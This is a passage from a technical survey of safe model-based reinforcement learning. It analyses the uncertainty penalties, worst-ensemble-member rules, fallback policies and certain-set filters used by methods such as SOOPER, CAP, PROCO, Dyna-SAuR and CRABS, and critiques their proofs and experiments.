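With a discounted budget of 25, the discounted sum of the spread must stay below $25/10{,}100 \approx 0.0025$, even if the predicted cost is zero. The discount weights add up to 100, so the average spread must be below about 0.000025, or 1/4,000 of the noise. If only one state dimension were uncertain and its spread shrank like the standard error of an average, reaching this level would take about 16 million measurements at a single state and action.

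The bound becomes useless while the spread is still small. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, but the penalty alone exceeds 100 once the average spread reaches 0.0001.

Loose steps in the proof make the weight larger than necessary. The well-calibrated condition holds in each dimension separately, so the length of the error vector is at most $\beta\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$, and the factor $1+\sqrt{d_S}$ can be dropped. The overlap between two Gaussians also gives a limit about 0.4 times as large as the ratio of error to noise. The weight shrinks further if the fallback policy incurs no cost after 20 steps, whatever state it starts from, because $V$ is then at most 18.2 instead of 100.

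| Successive changes to the calculation | Penalty weight | Average spread that uses up the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in Theorem 1 | 10,100 | 0.000025 |
| Without the dimension factor | 1,980 | 0.00013 |
| With the tighter Gaussian limit | 790 | 0.00032 |
| With a fallback policy that incurs no cost after 20 steps | 144 | 0.0017 |

Together the changes reduce the weight by a factor of 70. Even if the predicted cost is zero, the permitted spread is still less than a fiftieth of the noise.

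An agent that used the full weight would probably hand over at once in most realistic tasks, so engineers tune the weight. In doing so, they implicitly assume a limit on how much damage errors do. If $\lambda = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, the smoothness version of the argument requires that moving the next state by one unit raise later cost by at most about 5. Engineers might be able to defend that assumption for a fallback policy that simply brakes, but they would need a separate argument, because good results with $\lambda = 10$ on some tasks do not establish it.

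### The assumptions when an ensemble supplies the spread

When $\sigma_n$ comes from an ensemble, as in SOOPER's experiments, calibration is the least supported assumption, but the bound requires less calibration than the theorem assumes. The bound uses the model only along simulated trajectories that begin with one exploring action and then follow the fallback policy. The model's error may exceed $\beta\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$ at some steps, as long as the discounted sum of the errors is at most $\beta$ times the discounted sum of the spread.

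This is an advantage because the fallback policy is fixed. Engineers can run it before learning starts and compare the model's errors with its spread along the resulting trajectories, whereas a reward-seeking policy changes with every episode. But the fallback policy takes over wherever the exploring policy has brought the agent. If engineers have tested braking only from 2 metres per second and the exploring policy learns to drive at 5, the handover at that speed is untested. Training may even push the exploring policy toward such states, since it can earn more reward where the model underestimates the cost of handing over. Engineers would have to include these states in their tests and keep testing as the exploring policy changed.

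The safety argument requires the cost function to be bounded, but it does not need the smoothness assumption. The formula for $\lambda$ contains no smoothness constant, and Wendl and colleagues use these constants in their analysis of reward. In their experiments, a simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 inside a hazard zone and 0 just outside it. This cost function is bounded, but it violates the smoothness assumption because it jumps at the zone's boundary.

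The norm bound provides $\beta$ for a Gaussian process but not for an ensemble. The safety argument still holds if one assumes calibration directly instead, but that assumption then has no justification.

The overlap argument requires more than light-tailed noise. Wendl and colleagues note that their analysis extends from Gaussian noise to a richer class of sub-Gaussian noise, which has no heavy tails. But this class includes noise that takes only the values −0.1 and +0.1, and with such noise even a tiny model error removes all overlap between the predicted and real distributions. Many physical systems also have some state variables with almost no noise. A car's next position, for example, follows almost exactly from its current position and velocity. The formula would give such a system an enormous weight, so the argument would have to use smoothness for those variables.

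The assumption about the fallback policy has two parts. The policy must meet the constraint in every model that is plausible before learning starts, and it must incur no more cost than the optimal policy from any state. Safety depends only on the first part. Without the second, Wendl and colleagues explain, SOOPER may converge to the best policy it can safely reach instead of the best safe policy overall.

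In the experiments, the agent also learns the cost function. The theory covers this by adding $\beta_n$ times the cost model's spread to the predicted cost, provided the cost model is also well calibrated. But a cautious fallback policy produces few collisions to learn from, so the ensemble members are more likely to agree wrongly that the cost is low. A bound on errors in the dynamics would not correct this.

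### What the experiments measured

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks: navigating around hazards, driving a race car, swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged robot walk, and making a humanoid walk. They trained each fallback policy in a simulator whose physics differed from the test environment. For example, the training simulator for the race car left out the interaction between tyres and ground. Training also penalised cost where randomised versions of the simulator disagreed, to make the fallback policy cautious.

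Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods that started from the same policies. SAILR also switches to a backup policy, while CRPO and a primal-dual method solve constrained problems without a safety guarantee during learning. They ran every method with five random seeds and estimated each policy's average cost from 128 trajectories. SOOPER's largest recorded cost stayed within budget on all five tasks. Its reward was at least as high as that of any other method that met the constraint. The costs were undiscounted totals, which cannot be lower than the discounted costs in the theorem, so the test was strict in this respect.

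SOOPER also met its constraint when it controlled the cart from camera images, and in a navigation task where MOPO trained its fallback policy on 2 million recorded transitions. In that task, SOOPER therefore used the same kind of penalty both to train the fallback policy and to decide when to use it.

The hardware test used the remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while receiving commands 60 times per second. There were delays in both its control and its position measurements. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the simulator-trained fallback policy and met the constraint throughout learning. It also met the constraint in a second version whose fallback policy came from about ten minutes of real driving data.

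This is good evidence that the complete system can learn without exceeding an average cost limit, but much weaker evidence for the probability stated in the theorem. Even if one learning run in five broke the constraint, five runs would all be safe about a third of the time. Wendl and colleagues write that the ensemble gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice, but they support this with reward and cost curves rather than by comparing the spread with the model's actual error.

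### How much the fallback policy contributes

An agent that always followed a safe fallback policy would meet the constraint no matter how bad its ensemble was. The ensemble matters only when the agent takes risks beyond those of the fallback policy, and the experiments give partial evidence of how much it matters.

CRPO and the primal-dual method started from the same policies as SOOPER but did not reliably meet the constraint during learning, so a safe starting point is not enough by itself. When Wendl and colleagues added SOOPER's check and fallback to CRPO, the combination learned safely, though more slowly than SOOPER. The fallback therefore seems important, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the spread penalty, which was added at the same time.

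The ablation of the penalty weight comes closer to isolating the effect of the spread. On the cart and pole task, SOOPER met the constraint consistently with larger weights and earned more reward with smaller ones, so the penalty did affect behaviour there. This doesn't show that the spread was large where the model's error was large. A larger weight also makes the agent hand over earlier, which could improve safety even if the spread were poorly related to the error.

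Other ablations suggest that much of the safety comes from the fallback policy. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the fallback policies had been trained without such disturbances. SOOPER still met the constraint on all five tasks, which they attribute to sufficiently conservative fallback policies. In a navigation task with a smaller goal, SAILR met the constraint with a hand-written backup policy that only braked, though it learned more slowly than SOOPER.

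Wendl and colleagues also tried three fallback policies with different degrees of caution, and SOOPER was safe with all of them. They had trained each policy to be cautious enough to handle the mismatch between its simulator and the test environment, so they did not test an unsafe fallback policy.

SOOPER used the fallback policy less often as training progressed, possibly because the ensemble had become accurate enough to certify more actions. The exploring policy might also have learned to stay away from the limit, which the early endings in its simulated training encourage. Without those early endings, the agent continued to incur high costs on the cart and race car tasks.

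A more direct test would keep the fallback policy fixed and replace the spread at every state with its average value. This would preserve the average penalty but remove the information about where the model is uncertain. If both versions violated the constraint equally often, the ensemble's disagreement would have contributed little to safety beyond a constant margin.

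## Penalising predicted cost and planning against the worst model

The penalty weight in SOOPER's proof is too large for most tasks, so engineers choose a smaller one by hand. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) instead adjusts the weight automatically, using the cost that the agent actually incurs. Other methods use no weight and judge a plan by its highest predicted cost across the ensemble members. The two approaches can rate the same plan differently, as in the braking example.

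### A penalty weight that follows the observed cost

Ma and colleagues call their method CAP, for conservative and adaptive penalty. Before each episode $k$, CAP retrains its model on all the data so far and looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_k\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le d,$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The agent runs this policy for one episode and records the episode's total cost, $\hat J_k$. CAP then updates the weight:

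$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha(\hat J_k - d)\big).$$

Suppose the budget $d$ is 25, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the weight is 1. An episode with a cost of 45 raises the weight to 3. Four episodes with a cost of 20 each then lower it back to 1, the value at which the agent exceeded its budget.

Ma and colleagues describe the rule as a proportional-integral controller, though as written it has only the integral part. The weight equals its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the accumulated excess cost, except when the rule clips it at zero. Many model-free methods update a Lagrange multiplier the same way, but their multiplier scales the cost itself, whereas CAP's weight scales only the uncertainty.

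### Feedback after a violation

The update rule does guarantee something. Each update adds at least $\alpha(\hat J_k - d)$ to the weight, so after $K$ episodes, starting from $\lambda_0$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \hat J_k \;\le\; d + \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\alpha K}.$$

If the penalty weight stays bounded, any amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, no matter how badly calibrated the model is.

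But it is an average over episodes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a weight that rises from 1 to 21 is consistent with a total excess of 200. Over 100 episodes that is only 2 per episode, but one crash could account for all 200. SOOPER's theorem is meant to keep the expected cost of every episode within budget, which requires the algorithm to reject a bad policy before the agent runs it. CAP raises its weight only after an episode has gone over budget. It also lowers the weight after every episode that stays under budget, so a long run of such episodes makes the agent less cautious even if the model has learned nothing about dangerous states.

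Feedback can find the right weight if the uncertainty estimate is too small by a constant factor, but no weight helps where the estimate is zero. Raising the weight only drives the agent away from places where the estimate is above zero. The error remains until CAP retrains the model on data from the violation.

Ma and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not depend on feedback, for environments with finitely many states and actions. It uses no ensemble. The uncertainty estimate comes from $n(s,a)$, the number of times that the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$:

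$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)} \ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this formula gives an upper bound on the total variation distance between the learned and true transition probabilities at every state and action. When the bound holds, any policy that satisfies the penalised constraint, with the weight from the proof, also satisfies the real constraint. To cover all $K$ episodes of training, the formula needs an extra factor of $K$ inside the logarithm.

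The formula needs a lot of data to give a useful bound. Ma and colleagues tested CAP on grids of 64 squares with four possible moves, using 30 rounds of 500 steps. If the agent spread its steps evenly, it would have tried each move on each square about 59 times by the end. With $\delta = 0.05$, $u$ would then be about 1.16, even without the factor for multiple episodes. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound would be uninformative. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty can be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint. In practice they use $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ with an adaptive weight, which the theorem does not cover.

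In the reported tests on 100 randomly generated grids, CAP never violated the constraint. An average of 0.7 policies per run violated it with a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, and 10.2 did with no penalty. CAP also earned more reward than any version with a fixed positive weight.

Two details make this result less clear. CAP finds its first weight by starting from a high value, such as 10, and halving it until some policy satisfies the constraint, while the fixed weights never exceeded 0.1. The cautious start might therefore explain the lack of violations just as well as feedback does. CAP's first policy also earned more on average than the best safe policy, which is impossible within the constraint. Ma and colleagues explain that the first policy may violate the constraint, so their count of zero violations probably excludes it.

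### A running robot and a racing car

The larger experiments used ensembles of five networks and a constrained version of the cross-entropy method for planning. In the first task, a simulated half-cheetah had to keep its speed below half that of an expert agent. In the second, a car had to drive round a track without skidding, using only overhead images. The table compares CAP with versions that kept the weight fixed. Reward and cost are averages over the last ten episodes.

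| Penalty weight | Cheetah: reward | Cost (limit 152) | Violations in 100 episodes | Car: reward | Cost (limit 0) | Violations in 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

On the cheetah task, a fixed weight of 1 avoided every violation. The adaptive version also started at 1 and ended with a third more reward, but with 1.7 violations. Feedback therefore improved reward here by using up slack in the constraint. It saved the engineers from finding the right weight, but it did not make the agent safer than the best fixed weight did.

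The racing task is a strange test of adaptation because the weight can only rise or stay the same. The cost limit is zero and cost is never negative, so the observed cost cannot fall below the limit. The car skidded in almost half of its training episodes.

CAP still compares well with the model-free methods of the time. On the cheetah task, PPO-Lagrangian earned about the same reward as CAP after ten times as many steps (1 million) and broke the limit in 108 episodes. On the racing task, FOCOPS earned slightly more reward than CAP after five times as many steps, with 581 violations. Each CAP run took about 10 hours on one graphics card. Ma and colleagues state the number of random seeds only for the grids.

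These results provide only limited evidence about ensemble spread. On the cheetah task, CAP used MOPO's estimator for $u$, which ignores disagreement between the members' mean predictions. Only the racing task used disagreement, measured as the variance among five networks that predict the next internal state of an image model. Skidding is a yes-or-no cost, so CAP added the penalty to a classifier's score and counted a step as unsafe if the sum was positive. The argument for using spread to obtain an upper bound on cost does not apply to a penalty added this way.

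### Penalising variance without a constraint

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, leave out the cost function altogether. Their planner is PETS with each particle assigned to one member for the whole rollout. It scores a sequence of $H$ actions by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,\omega,$$

where $\omega$ measures how much the particles' predicted states vary. To compute $\omega$, the planner takes the variance of the particles at each step, divides it by the average variance that earlier rollouts had at the same step, and averages the result over all steps and state dimensions.

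The division stops the last steps of a plan from dominating the score merely because predictions spread out over time. It also removes the scale, so an $\omega$ of 2 means that the predictions vary twice as much as usual, whether the usual variation is a millimetre or a metre. The planner can therefore use $\omega$ to rank plans by uncertainty, but not to bound any quantity.

Radic Webster and Flach tested the planner on a cart that balances a pole. They trained the ensemble on random movements after deleting every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side, then kept it fixed. Over three seeds, the penalty reduced the time the agent spent in the deleted region, although the agent had no information about where that region was. It also reduced the reward and made both measures vary less between runs.

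So the variance did distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones in a simple task, but a pole at 7 degrees is not dangerous. The method treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe, and both assumptions can be wrong. If a car had crashed into the same wall hundreds of times, its model would predict the next crash accurately, $\omega$ would be low, and only the reward could steer the planner away from the wall. A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty, whereas a cost constraint rules out over-budget plans regardless of their reward.

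### The robust cross-entropy method

Liu and colleagues use the worst ensemble member instead of a penalty. Their planner samples 500 sequences of eight actions. It averages the predicted reward of each sequence over the members, but computes the cost as

$$\sum_{t} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, \max_{b}\, c\big(s^{b}_{t+1}\big),$$

where $s^b_{t+1}$ is the state that member $b$ predicts in its own rollout, $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for cost. A sequence is acceptable only if no member predicts a violation at any step. The planner keeps the 12 acceptable sequences with the highest reward, samples new sequences near them, and repeats this up to eight times.

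If no sequence is acceptable, the planner keeps the 12 with the lowest cost. Liu and colleagues set $\gamma_c$ to 0.4, which makes a violation at one step count for more than violations at all later steps combined. The planner therefore prefers whichever sequence puts off its first predicted violation the longest. This gives the agent a chance to find a way to avoid the violation when it replans at the next step. The delay does not help if a crash is already unavoidable.

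The experiments used Safety Gym's goal tasks, which penalise contact with fragile vases as well as hazards. They covered two robots, a simple one called Point and a wheeled one called Car, and two levels of difficulty. The model received the objects' relative coordinates, which are easier to predict, instead of the usual simulated lidar readings. The two model-based baselines used the same learned models but subtracted a large penalty from the reward for each predicted violation.

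Averaged over three seeds, the robust method had 7 violations in the first 10,000 training steps with the Car robot on the easier level, compared with 104 and 139 for the baselines. Its worst result was 231 violations with the Point robot on the harder level, where the baselines had 746 and 601. Its reward was slightly lower. A model-free method needed 4 million steps to converge on the easier Point task, while the model-based methods needed about 10,000, half of them random.

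The comparison shows that the planner as a whole works much better than subtracting a penalty, but it does not isolate the effect of the worst-member rule. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to a different part of the method, which discards unsafe sequences before the planner averages the best-scoring ones. Without this step, most of the best-scoring sequences near an obstacle may be unsafe, and averaging them moves the planner's next samples towards the danger. Testing a version that kept this filter but used the members' average cost would show how much the worst-member rule adds.

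### Two verdicts on one braking manoeuvre

In the braking example, the obstacle is 21 metres away. The mean plus two spreads is $19.4 + 2 \times 0.87 = 21.1$ metres, so a rule based on that number rejects the manoeuvre. The worst member predicts 20.8 metres, so the worst-member rule accepts it.

With five members, the first rule can never be the less cautious of the two. If the highest of $B$ predictions lies $x$ above the mean, the other deviations must add up to $-x$, so their squares add up to at least $x^2/(B-1)$. The squares of all $B$ deviations add up to $B\sigma_n^2$, which gives

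$$x \le \sigma_n\sqrt{B-1}.$$

With five members, the highest prediction can lie at most two spreads above the mean. The two rules give the same number only if all five members agree, or if four agree and the fifth predicts a longer distance. With more members, the highest prediction can lie more than two spreads above the mean, so the worst-member rule can be stricter.

The rules also differ when one network predicts a shorter stopping distance. If the lowest prediction were 14 metres instead of 18.2, the mean would fall to 18.6 metres, but the spread would rise to 2.37 metres, and the mean plus two spreads would be 23.3 metres. The shorter prediction would therefore make the manoeuvre look more dangerous under that rule. The spread counts deviations in both directions equally, which makes sense only if uncertainty is roughly symmetric. The worst member would still predict 20.8 metres.

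Even with symmetry, the probability that the true stopping distance exceeds the mean by more than two spreads depends on the shape of the distribution. It is 2.3% for a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, but could be as high as 20% if only the mean and standard deviation were known.

The worst-member rule doesn't require symmetry, but it assumes that the truth lies within the range of the members. If the five members and the true dynamics were independent draws from the same posterior, each of the six would be equally likely to have the longest stopping distance, so the true distance would exceed all five predictions with a probability of one in six. The LAMBDA algorithm (As et al., 2022) is designed to come closer to this setting. It samples world models from an approximate posterior and uses the highest of their predicted costs. How often the true cost exceeds every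 sampled cost then depends on the quality of the approximation and the number of samples.

The number of ensemble members is an extra safety setting that engineers may not notice. If predictions follow a normal distribution, the highest of five averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 averages 2.5. Liu and colleagues used four members for the Point robot and five for the Car, so their planner was slightly more cautious with the Car for the same amount of disagreement. With a penalty, adding members makes the estimate of the spread more precise but does not systematically move the margin in this way.

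So far neither rule has accounted for noise. If stopping distances also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres and the worst member is right, the car hits the obstacle 37% of the time, even though that member's mean predicted stopping point is short of it. Averaged over all five members, the probability of a collision is about 8%, so a chance constraint with a limit of 5% would reject the manoeuvre that the worst-member rule accepts. Liu and colleagues assume that the environment has no noise, and their networks predict only a single next state.

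The worst-member rule has one clear advantage over a penalty on the spread of predicted states, because disagreement between members matters only when it affects the predicted cost. In an empty car park, five members might disagree by several metres about where a car will stop, but none of them predicts a collision. The worst-member cost is therefore zero, while the spread penalty still applies. Next to a wall, the same disagreement might include one member that predicts a crash, and the worst-member rule would then reject the plan.

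### Labelling data by the worst of five models

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst-member idea to label training data. Its method, PROCO, learns from a fixed dataset that contains no safety violations, for example because a human operator always stopped the robot just before a collision. Such data contain states from which a crash is already unavoidable, and an ordinary learner treats these states as safe.

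A language model first writes a cost function from a verbal description of the constraint, and is told to make it slightly too cautious. The function is tested on up to 100 known unsafe examples and should flag all of them, along with between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If it doesn't, the language model tries again, up to ten times. In one task, the robot was unsafe within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first function flagged 2% of the safe data, the second flagged 40%, and the third extended the hazard distance to 0.45 metres.

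PROCO trains seven dynamics models and keeps the five with the lowest error on held-out data. It starts from a recorded state, adds random noise to the policy's action, and uses a randomly chosen one of the five models to predict the next state. If any of the five predicts an unsafe next state, PROCO labels the transition unsafe. An existing offline algorithm then uses these simulated violations to learn which states lead to unsafe ones.

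In the braking example, this rule labels the manoeuvre safe because all five predictions are below 21 metres. If the cautious cost function counted any stop beyond 20.5 metres as a collision, the prediction of 20.8 metres would make the manoeuvre unsafe. The label then depends on a margin that is set by the language model and does not grow where the predictions are more uncertain.

The first version of PROCO's proof assumes that the true next state is always among the ensemble's predictions, which Xue and colleagues say is rarely true in practice. They replace this assumption with a limit on each model's error along a rollout. This gives a weaker result, which weakens further as the number of steps to the violation grows.

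The PROCO experiments added the method to three offline algorithms and covered 17 simulated tasks with three seeds. A task counted as safe if the average cost per episode was at most 10. The best combination was PROCO with FISOR. FISOR alone was safe on none of the tasks, with an average cost 10.7 times the threshold. Adding PROCO made it safe on 15 and cut its average cost to 0.6 times the threshold, but average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards in the dataset. Training for one task took about 2.7 hours on one graphics card, most of it spent on the policy.

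Most of this improvement occurs without the ensemble. When Xue and colleagues removed the dynamics models and only relabelled the recorded data with the cautious cost function, the average cost fell to 1.27 times the threshold. Adding the models roughly halved that cost. When they kept the models but dropped the instruction to be cautious, the cost was 1.51 times the threshold. They did not compare the any-of-five rule with a label from a single model, so the rule's own contribution is unknown.

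The simulated rollouts in the main experiments were one step long. The average cost rose to 0.87 times the threshold with two steps and 4.41 times with five. The increase was mostly in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, and Xue and colleagues attribute it to model error. The way PROCO applies the worst-member rule may also contribute. Unlike in Liu and colleagues' separate rollouts, all five models predict from the same simulated state, so their disagreement leaves out errors from earlier steps, as in the model that Singh studied.

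## Keeping the agent where the models agree

Under a penalty, a plan may pass through states where the model is very uncertain, as long as its penalised cost stays within budget. Other methods forbid such states. They set a threshold on the model's epistemic uncertainty, call the states and actions below it the certain set, and treat leaving this set as a failure, like a collision.

The agent is safe if the model is accurate everywhere in the certain set and the agent can stay inside that set and away from failure. An algorithm can observe whether the ensemble members agree but not whether they are accurate, so the first condition needs evidence from outside the ensemble. The second needs a policy that always leaves the agent a safe option within that set.

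### What each premise requires

A threshold can work with a less accurate uncertainty estimate than a penalty can, because the spread only has to rank the regions correctly by error. In the earlier example with three regions, a penalty needed $\beta = 4$ to cover the error of 12 centimetres beside the obstacle, where the spread was 3 centimetres. A threshold of 2.5 centimetres excludes that region, and the largest remaining error is 4 centimetres. But a threshold of 3.5 centimetres would include that region, and engineers cannot tell which threshold is right without measuring some errors.

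"Accurate" also needs a number. Suppose that everywhere in the certain set, the total variation distance between the model's and the environment's next-state distributions is at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that in the model, a policy fails or leaves the certain set within $T$ steps with probability at most $\delta$. We can then pair simulated runs with real ones so that, as long as they have agreed so far and stayed in the certain set, they separate at the next step with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This gives

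$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{real}}(\text{failure within } T \text{ steps}) \le \delta + T\varepsilon.$$

With $\delta$ at 1%, $\varepsilon$ at 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound is 11%, mostly from model error. As in MOPO's analysis, using total variation distance makes the bound useless for a system with almost no noise. Such a system needs a margin around the failure states wide enough to absorb the model's errors.

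The second premise can fail even with a perfect model. Kim and colleagues had their vehicles' planner apply both a gradual and a hard penalty to uncertain states during deployment. Such a planner predicts only a limited number of steps ahead, so it might drive a robot down a familiar corridor that ends in unfamiliar ground, with no room to turn round.

### Dyna-SAuR's certain set and filter

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter that corrects the agent's actions before they can lead into such a dead end. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns the filter inside the model from initial data and a definition of failure, whereas SOOPER receives its fallback policy in advance.

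The model is an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks. At each simulated step, the algorithm draws a value for the environment's noise, then computes the entropy $\mathbb{H}$ of whatever remains uncertain about the next state because of missing data. The certain set is

$$\mathcal{E} = \{(s_t,a_t) : \mathbb{H}(\hat S_{t+1}) \le \eta\},$$

where $\hat S_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state and $\eta$ is the threshold. For a Gaussian with independent dimensions, entropy depends only on the product of the standard deviations. Uncertainties of 10 centimetres in one direction and 0.1 in another therefore give the same entropy as 1 centimetre in both. As written, the definition could count a state as certain even though the model is very uncertain about the one variable that matters for safety.

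A state can be safe at present and still lead inevitably to failure. Eisele and colleagues give the example of a car on a slope whose engine is too weak to keep it from rolling into the crash zone. They call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure from there, and they add certainty to this condition. The states from which the agent can keep both safety and certainty are

$$\mathcal{S}_V(\mathcal{E}) = \Big\{ s : \max_\pi\, \mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\hat S_t \text{ safe and } (\hat S_t, A_t) \in \mathcal{E} \text{ for all } t \le T \,\big|\, S_0 = s\big] \ge 1-\delta \Big\}.$$

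The horizon $T$ is finite because the noise is unbounded, which rules out a promise for all time.

At every state, the filter uses a flat boundary to separate allowed actions from forbidden ones. If the control policy proposes a forbidden action, the agent takes the nearest allowed one. For a cart that accepts forces between −1 and 1, the filter might allow only forces of at least 0.5. It would then replace a proposed force of 0.2 with 0.5 and leave a proposed force of 0.8 unchanged.

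The filter earns a reward of 1 for each step in which the simulated agent is both safe and certain. On leaving, it receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and the rollout ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is −100, and a rollout that leaves after $T_F$ steps has a total discounted reward of

$$\frac{1 - 2\gamma^{T_F}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is −100 for an immediate exit, about 0 for an exit after 69 steps and close to 100 for a very late one. Training also penalises the filter for forbidding more actions than necessary.

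Eisele and colleagues prove that the filter's expected reward $Q$ gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_F] \ge \log_\gamma\left(\frac{1 - (1-\gamma)Q}{2}\right).$$

A value of 50, for example, guarantees an average of at least 138 steps. This guarantee holds for the true value of $Q$ in the model, which a network can only estimate, and an average is a poor guide to the chance of an early failure. Discounting also gives late failures very little weight. A value of 99 out of 100 is compatible with a 76% probability of leaving the certain safe set at step 500, the length of an episode in the experiments. Limiting that probability to 5% would require a value above 99.93. This weakness may matter little in practice, since changing $\gamma$ to 0.98 or 0.995 made no significant difference to reward or failures on the simpler of the two test tasks.

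The algorithm stops training the filter once the average length of its test rollouts in the model no longer improves. It does not check that the filter reaches the probability $1-\delta$ in the definition.

### How the certain set grows

After training the filter, Dyna-SAuR trains the control policy in the model and in the real environment, with the filter active in both. It adds the new transitions to the dataset, retrains the ensemble, and trains the filter and control policy again from scratch. More data should make the ensemble members agree over a larger region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

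This growth depends on extrapolation. If the filter works, the agent enters a new state only after that state has joined the certain set, so the members must agree about it before the agent has collected any data there. The agent's first visit to each new state therefore relies on the first premise where that premise has the least support, because networks can agree and still be wrong away from their data.

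Small steps reduce this risk if the dynamics are smooth, but help less if the dynamics change abruptly, as when a walking robot's foot touches the ground.

### Failures on CartPole and Walker

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks. In the first, which has four state variables and one action, a cart balancing a pole had to reach a goal near the end of its track without leaving the track or letting the pole lean too far. In the second, Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six actions had to walk while keeping its height and torso angle within limits. If the robot jumps too hard, no action in the air can prevent the resulting violation, so the filter has to act before the jump.

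Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than each of the three other methods, averaged over ten random seeds. On the cart task, it had at most one failure per seed and earned the highest reward of the safe methods. On Walker, it earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian. Infoprop-Dyna, which uses the same kind of model without a safety mechanism, earned more on both tasks.

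Failures were counted only after the initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for Walker. A stabilising controller collected these data without any safety constraint, with added noise and a random action in place of its own at every second step. For Walker, the controller was a partly trained reinforcement learning agent. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the methods that could not use recorded data received the same number of uncounted steps in the environment. But the results measure safety only after a long unsafe phase.

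The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the certain set. In separate tests, Eisele and colleagues removed the filter's compact description of the boundary, the penalty on restrictiveness, and the special choice of starting states. Without the compact description, the filter was unreliable. They did not report a version that kept the filter but dropped the certainty requirement, so an unknown share of the improvement may come from avoiding predicted failures alone.

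### A direct check of the first premise

According to Eisele and colleagues, safety transfers to the environment "only insofar as" the model approximates the dynamics well everywhere in the certain set. They tested this on the cart task by comparing the mean prediction with the true next state, using the models from the first five iterations of one training run. They used two grids of 81 by 81 states and 32 random actions at each state, or about 210,000 comparisons per grid and model.

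For every state-action pair in the certain set, the predicted next state was less than 0.01 from the true one. The region with errors this small was considerably larger than the certain set, so the threshold was cautious. SOOPER's experiments lacked this comparison between uncertainty and actual error.

However, the grids covered only part of the state space. One varied the cart's position and speed with the pole upright and at rest, and the other varied the pole's angle and angular velocity with the cart at rest in the centre. Neither included states in which the cart moves fast near the end of the track with its pole leaning, which the task encourages. Walker, whose dynamics are harder to learn, had no such check.

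The check also covered only single steps. The filter receives the real state at every step, which corrects errors in the agent's position, but simulated rollouts determine which actions it allows. If the cart's simulated position were off by another 0.01 in the same direction at every step, the error would reach 1 after 100 steps, and the goal is only 0.7 from the end of the track. Most errors were probably far smaller than the limit of 0.01, but Dyna-SAuR's definition includes no margin for them, since a simulated state just short of the failure boundary counts as fully safe.

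### Learned barrier certificates

*Learning Barrier Certificates* uses disagreement to restrict the agent without setting a threshold on it. Its algorithm, CRABS, trains a network $h$ that assigns a number to every state. The number must be at least zero at the starting state and negative at every unsafe state. If $h(s) \ge 0$, $h$ must also be at least zero at every next state that any ensemble member predicts from $s$ under the current policy. If the true next state is always among the predictions, $h$ stays at least zero at every step, so the agent never reaches an unsafe state.

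The more the members' predictions differ, the more next states must pass the safety check, and the fewer states CRABS can certify. During exploration, the agent checks actions from a noisy version of its policy and uses the certified policy if none passes.

CRABS replaces the grid of Berkenkamp and colleagues with a random search for states that violate the last condition, and it trains $h$ on the states it finds. This avoids the rapid growth in the number of grid points, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. The set of predictions contains only the members' means, so a proof would also require one network to be exactly right, as with ActSafe. *Learning Barrier Certificates* treats calibration as an open problem and states that it provides no end-to-end formal guarantee.

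CRABS had no violations in four runs on each of four pendulum and cart tasks. Three of the tasks rewarded the agent for going close to the safety limit, for instance by swinging a pole as far as possible without letting it fall. Earlier methods had at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on a simple pendulum. CRABS had many violations when a hand-made function replaced the learned $h$, so the ensemble alone did not keep the agent safe.

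All four tasks had two to four state variables. With more variables, it became harder to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated even on the training distribution, and the proof requires more than that.

### A safe plan under every member

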